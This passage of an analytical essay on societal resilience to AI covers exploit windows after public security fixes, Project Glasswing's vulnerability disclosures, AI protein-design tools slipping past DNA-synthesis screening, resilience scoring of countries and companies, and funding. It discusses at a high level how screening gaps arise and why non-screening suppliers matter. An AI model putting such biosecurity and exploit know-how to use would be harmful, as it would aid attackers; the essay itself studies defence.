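Open models have since caught up. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits from the public fixes for six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, before users could have received the updates. Mozilla had repaired flaws faster than almost anyone, but was still exposed between publishing its repairs and delivering them. Digital Today describes real attackers exploiting two flaws in other open-source tools about 10 and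 20 hours after the flaws became public.

A therefore has to include every step until the update is running on users' machines. A company can shorten the last steps by publishing the repair and the update at the same time. Anthropic plans to cut its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027. The shorter period may push well-staffed projects to work faster, but a volunteer with a 40-week queue would see more flaws become public before repairing them.

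So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws the project uncovered. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found evidence of real attacks on only two. This is weak evidence that the defence worked. The repairs may have come in time, but the flaws may also have been of little use to criminals, who have plenty of older ones. The figure also leaves out secret attacks and flaws that are still unpublished.

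### Biology: slower attackers and slower defenders

Someone who gets a hacking tool can use it the same afternoon. Someone who gets advice on making a pathogen still has to do the physical work. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan list the obstacles as materials, specialised equipment and the practical know-how that people acquire in a laboratory. If these take P months, society is exposed for

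A − (L + P)

months. With L at 6 and A at 12, a P of six months or more removes the exposure. P isn't the same for everyone, however. It may be years for a novice and close to zero for a trained team with its own laboratory, and AI that gave good practical advice would shorten it.

Defences also take time to build. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating the population took much longer. Developers can't start work on a vaccine for a new pathogen until somebody has identified it, so restricting access to AI doesn't give them a head start. But it can give governments time to prepare defences that work against many diseases, such as stocks of masks and spare vaccine factories.

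Screening is different, because defenders can improve it before any attack. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences. AI protein design tools created a gap in this defence, because they can alter a protein so that it no longer resembles the listed version but might still work the same way. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues measured the gap in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025). They generated more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern on a computer and ran them through four screening programs.

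The programs missed many of the altered versions. The researchers told the suppliers before telling the public, much as security researchers do with software flaws, and worked with the suppliers to fix the programs. The updated programs caught, on average, 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been dangerous, or whether the 3% that the updated programs missed were among them.

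This repair was easier to deliver than most of those in Project Glasswing because only a few suppliers had to act, but it still depends on DNA companies installing the update. If companies that handle 80% of orders installed it and the rest didn't screen at all, the system would catch about 78% of such orders placed at random. A determined attacker would look for a company that doesn't screen, so those companies matter far more than the 3% of such orders that the updated software misses. Requiring every company to screen by law would probably reduce the risk more than improving the software would.

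### Which defenders have the advantage

The offence–defence balance is whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. Evidence from Glasswing suggests that the same capability can help attackers in some settings and defenders in others. The ability to find flaws favours defenders when one organisation owns the software, can afford to search it with the best models and can update users' machines automatically. Browser makers and large cloud companies nearly meet these conditions, though the delay before an update reaches users is still a weakness.

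Attackers have the advantage when defenders need many separate people to act. Volunteers may take months to repair a flaw in their software, and it may take months more for every hospital that uses the software to install the repair. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient on its own, and want schools, hospitals and power grids to get AI-assisted testing too. These institutions would also need people to do the repairs, and protections, such as multi-factor authentication, that don't depend on any one repair arriving in time.

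In biology, screening currently favours defenders where every supplier takes part, and the difficulty of the physical steps gives some protection against novices. Once an outbreak starts, the attacker has the advantage, because an infection spreads by itself while a vaccine has to reach people one at a time.

Anthropic hopes that Glasswing will eventually produce "a permanent advantage for defenders". This could happen if programs contain a limited number of flaws and developers learn to catch new ones before release. Repeated searches of Firefox could help test this. The sudden jump to 271 flaws there shows that one model can miss most of what the next model finds. If later and more capable models found only a handful in the same code, that would suggest few remained, and a permanent advantage would look plausible. If each found hundreds more, defenders would have to start again whenever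 a new model came out.

Better records of repairs could also change the conclusion. Anthropic could publish how many of the serious flaws it reported in a given month had a repair five months later, and how many users had installed it. A share above 90% would mean that the present head start is nearly long enough for that software. If an open model matched a jump like Mythos Preview within weeks, the head start would be too short, since even Mozilla would have had little time.

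Independent testers could repeat the 2025 study of DNA screening with each new generation of design tools and include companies that had never taken part. If detection stayed near 97% and the number of companies that don't screen fell, defenders would be keeping up. If new tools got past the screening programs faster than suppliers could update the programs, governments would have to rely more on controlling laboratory equipment and materials.

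## Whether resilience can be measured and shown to work

Researchers can test a DNA screening program by sending it disguised sequences and counting how many get through. They can't test a whole country's resilience this way, because it shows only when something goes wrong, and a serious shock may come once in a generation. They usually have to judge it from what they can observe beforehand, such as hospital beds, backup systems and trained staff, without knowing how much each will matter.

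### What a quiet period proves

Suppose a country has a 5% chance each year of a cyberattack that closes most of its hospitals, and a programme halves that chance. The chance of going five years without such an attack is then 88% with the programme and 77% without it, so five years without one would be only weak evidence that the programme worked.

Quiet years can also have other causes. The criminals may have moved on to banks, or a software company may have fixed the flaw people were worried about. Bengio and colleagues mention that Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that looks for software flaws, reportedly foiled a real attempt to exploit one in 2025. In such a case the defender at least knows there was an attempt, but not how much damage it would have done.

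Frequent, separate events are easier to study. If each hospital had its own independent 5% risk, researchers could give the new defences to a random half of the hospitals and compare them with the rest. With about 900 hospitals in each group, a year-long study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 5% to 2.5%. But if all 1,800 hospitals use the same AI model and it fails everywhere on the same day, researchers have only one event to study. Such widespread shocks matter most for societal resilience, and they are the hardest to learn from.

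### Scoring a country

Milan Gandhi, Peter Cihon and two colleagues designed the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* for situations with little or no record of past shocks. Using a method from disaster research, they first define what makes a society resilient and then choose measurable indicators that can stand in for it. They sort the indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability means background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity includes emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity includes training more security specialists and measures that transform a system.

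The prototype deals with two dangers, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues tried it out on Australia using public data:

| Group | Indicator | Australian figure |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 (OECD average 4.6) |
| Vulnerability | Businesses with ten or more employees that had a cyber incident | 30.5% (OECD average 19.5%) |
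| Coping | Software developers on the website GitHub, as a proxy for security professionals | 1.8 million, 19th in the world |
| Coping | Hospitals that had held chemical or biological training in the past year | 2 of 6 in a Queensland survey |
| Adaptive | Government bodies that met required cybersecurity practices | 15% in 2024 |
| Adaptive | Legal duty to screen synthetic DNA before sale | None |

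Some of these indicators are only loosely connected to what they represent. Most developers on GitHub are not security specialists. Hospital beds count as an indicator of vulnerability, although hospitals also need them to cope with an outbreak. Gandhi and colleagues recognise this overlap. They considered a more precise definition of vulnerability, the harm that would occur if society didn't respond at all, but decided it would be too hard to apply.

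Measures of the same country can also conflict. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, even though only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required practices. The assessment also includes a B minus for Australia's emergency health plan, which the AI model Claude graded against a NATO standard.

Gandhi and colleagues concluded from individual indicators that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles, DNA screening, government cybersecurity and cyber workforce. They did not calculate a total score for the country, but the exercise was still useful as a checklist.

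### How weights change a ranking

A ministry that wanted a single score would also have to put the indicators on a common scale, decide how much each one counts, and choose a formula for combining them.

The choice of scale alone can change a country's score substantially. Australia, with 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, scores 54 out of 100 if full marks require matching the OECD average of 4.6, but only 25 if they require ten.

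Two invented countries illustrate the effect of weights. Scores are out of 100, and higher is always better. Country A scores 90 for low vulnerability, 60 for coping and 30 for adaptive capacity. Country B scores 45, 50 and 75.

| Way of combining the scores | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 60.0 | 56.7 | A |
| Average with half the weight on adaptive capacity | 52.5 | 61.3 | B |
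| Geometric mean with equal weights | 54.5 | 55.3 | B |
| Lowest of the three scores | 30 | 45 | B |

The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which penalises a country for being very weak in one area. In an ordinary average, A's healthy people and good hospitals can make up for its poor adaptive capacity. If w is the weight on adaptive capacity in that average and the other two groups share the rest equally, A scores 75 − 45w and B scores 47.5 + 27.5w. The ranking changes when w passes about 0.38, so raising the weight from 33% to 39% puts B ahead.

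Both weightings are reasonable: coping matters more to someone who expects a major attack next year, and adaptation matters more to someone who expects new kinds of attack for decades. Data on past shocks could help show which capacities matter, but there is very little of it for AI. A ranking that depends on such a small change in the weights shouldn't be used to decide which country gets money or praise.

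Turning the score into a target also lets a government look for the easiest ways to raise it. For example, it could raise the GitHub indicator by having every student open an account, without adding any security professionals. It is safer to publish the indicators separately and show how the ranking changes over a range of reasonable weights. Targets can then apply to something a drill can check, such as whether emergency departments meet their minimum standard when the admissions tool is off.

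Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that AI developers could use the results to adjust safeguards. If a country is resilient to cyberattacks, restricting a model's hacking ability might be a lower priority there. This makes sense for accidents that harm the model's own users, but much less for attacks, because a criminal could use the model in a well-defended country to attack a hospital in a poorly defended one. The developer would therefore need to know how vulnerable the possible victims are.

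The Covid-19 pandemic tested one such score, the Global Health Security Index, which supplies much of the Australian health data. Its first edition, in 2019, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both then suffered heavy losses. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, including two of the index's authors, corrected for undercounted deaths and for age differences between populations. They found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality, although the United States remained an exception. The index was therefore somewhat informative, but a high rank did not guarantee that a particular country would fare well.

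### Scoring a company

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) asked how a company's decisions affect a society's preparation for the AI systems that companies release. This reversed the framework's original question of how well prepared the society is. They focused on companies that deploy AI agents, whether or not those companies also train the underlying models.

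They started with recommendations for managing agents that experts at the University of California, Berkeley, had marked as high priority. They sorted these into the three groups and drew up 16 indicators: four for vulnerability, four for coping and eight for adaptive capacity. A company adds to vulnerability if, for example, it spreads agents widely and gives them broad authority. It adds to coping capacity if customers can stop an agent quickly and see what it did.

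Simons and colleagues applied this to Microsoft as an illustration. They searched 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords, read the matches and kept 142 excerpts. For each indicator, they asked whether Microsoft had made a firm commitment or only expressed a hope, and whether the company kept responsibility or passed it to customers. They deliberately gave Microsoft no overall score.

Microsoft's documents covered at length giving agents verifiable identities, testing their capabilities and using AI for cyberdefence, all of which help to sell its products. They were much weaker on commitments that could cost the company money or restrict its business, such as emergency shutdowns, compensation for people whom agents harm, and public reporting of incidents. Microsoft's framework calls for "further review and mitigations" of models in its highest risk tier but doesn't prohibit their deployment.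 The company also promotes agents as "digital workers" that can take on more tasks with less supervision, which Simons and colleagues count as adding to vulnerability.

The researchers describe Microsoft's profile as dominated by adaptive capacity, but this is partly a result of their method, since half of the indicators belong to that group. The number of excerpts also doesn't measure how well a company does. Risk thresholds had the most excerpts, with 25, yet the researchers found no firm red line. Error remediation had 15, but most were about repairing computer systems, not compensating people. A scorecard that counted excerpts would give Microsoft credit in two areas where the researchers found important gaps.

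Even someone who has read every excerpt must use judgement to classify them. The paper states that the documents don't discuss rapid intervention, but its own table lists a Microsoft product that detects and stops risky actions while an agent is running. Simons and colleagues propose testing whether independent readers would classify the excerpts the same way, and whether companies that score well have fewer or less severe incidents. Until someone runs these tests, the method is best for finding questions to ask a company. It can't show whether Microsoft has done what it describes, or whether the company does other useful things it hasn't published.

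### Evidence that particular measures work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that many resilience measures for AI are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated. Some of the available figures do not measure resilience itself. For example, one survey the report cites asked 409 people in 57 countries about preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so it measured their confidence rather than whether the infrastructure would survive an attack.

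Trials of similar measures from before the latest AI models give some idea of what to expect. In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues published experiments in which people read short tips on how to spot false news. Among almost 5,000 Americans, the tips improved the ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5%. They improved it by 17.5% in a highly educated online group in India, but had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India. The tips also made people somewhat more doubtful of accurate headlines. Several weeks later, the researchers could still detect the benefit in the United States but not in India. A government that copied the programme from another country could easily see less benefit.

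Training against phishing has done worse. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation over eight months, and randomly assigned different kinds of training to those who fell for them. On average, the failure rate of trained employees was less than two percentage points lower than that of untrained employees.

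For a firm, even that overstates the benefit. Suppose criminals write to 20 employees, each of whom has a 10% chance of clicking, and one click lets the criminals in. The chance that somebody clicks is 88%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8%, the chance that somebody clicks is still 81%. Multi-factor authentication is probably a better use of the same money, because it still helps after somebody has clicked.

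Tests of technical defences, such as the updated DNA screening programs and the redesigned interface in Liu and colleagues' experiment, have given clearer results. But each test covers only one part of a defence and doesn't show how much harm a country would avoid. Project Glasswing has the same limitation, since its records list flaws and repairs but not the attacks the repairs prevented.

Real disruptions could fill some of this gap if researchers prepared to study them. They could combine scans like those Tully and colleagues were running during the CrowdStrike outage with records of which hospitals had practised working without computers. Well-managed hospitals may both practise more and recover faster for other reasons, which could bias the comparison. A health ministry could avoid this problem by choosing at random which hospitals start drills first, then comparing them with the rest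 in the next outage.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra used American data on disasters, spending and elections to estimate that $1 spent on disaster preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. This estimate can't simply be applied to AI. Floods and storms return to the same places often enough for researchers to compare the damage before and after spending, and they don't adapt to the defenses built against them.

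### Why too few people pay

Healy and Malhotra also found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. A politician who prevents a disaster has little to show voters, especially because it is hard to prove that the prevention worked.

Private organisations spend too little on protection because, as Jackson explained, they pay its full cost while others share the benefits. Suppose a hospital group could pay $1 million for a defence that would save it $400,000 and save other hospitals, patients and insurers $3 million. Society would gain $2.4 million, but the group would have a reason to refuse because it would lose $600,000. A subsidy of just over $600,000 would be enough to change its decision. Governments could also use tax credits or guarantee to buy a useful product once somebody develops it. Bengio and colleagues add that AI developers bear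 only part of the possible cost of the risks they create. Legal liability addresses this by making those who cause harm pay more of its cost.

Known public funding specifically for resilience to AI is small. The UK AI Security Institute awarded grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects that protect societal systems. In the United States, DARPA funds work to convert old code into safer forms, and the government has worked with AI companies on a competition to secure critical software.

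The largest pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. It has promised $25 billion for AI resilience and curing diseases combined. It has not published how the money will be divided between them, and the only timeline it has given is "in the years ahead". In March 2026, OpenAI announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year.

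Until then the Foundation had spent very little on resilience. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a tax filing that shows about $41 million in grants for 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations that December, which probably accounts for nearly all of that total.

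Spending has since grown quickly. The OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese news report from December, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Much of that is for purposes other than resilience. Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and another $50 million went to community groups, arts organisations and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

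In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote in June 2026 that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, with more to follow. This is the clearest figure for resilience funding specifically. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of AI models. Work on the models wouldn't count as adaptation under Bernardi and colleagues' definition, so the amount for society's own defences is probably smaller than the total.

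OpenAI, the company, made a separate commitment in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company will support essential services, starting in the United States, with AI tools, training and technical help. A hospital may find this support very useful, but it can also make the hospital more dependent on one supplier. A $1 billion commitment that includes a company's own products is also hard to compare with $1 billion in cash.

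These sums look small beside spending on AI. OpenAI's Stargate project involves pledges of $500 billion for data centres and other infrastructure over four years. Spread evenly, that is about $342 million a day:

| Money for resilience | Time in which Stargate would spend as much |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute grants, up to £4 million | About 20 minutes |
| OpenAI Foundation resilience grants, $130 million | About 9 hours |
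| OpenAI's cyberdefence commitment, $1 billion | About 3 days |
| The Foundation's whole $25 billion pledge, including medical research | About 73 days |

The comparison covers only pledges, and it leaves out much ordinary spending that also protects people from AI, such as hospitals' budgets for backups and governments' budgets for public health. The two totals also need not be equal, because investors in data centres expect a return. A better test is whether the next dollar for resilience would prevent more than a dollar of harm, but for most measures against AI nobody has the data to tell. Evaluation would be cheap by comparison. If the OpenAI Foundation set aside 5% of its $130 million to test what the other 95% achieved, it would have $6.5 million, more than all the UK institute's grants combined.
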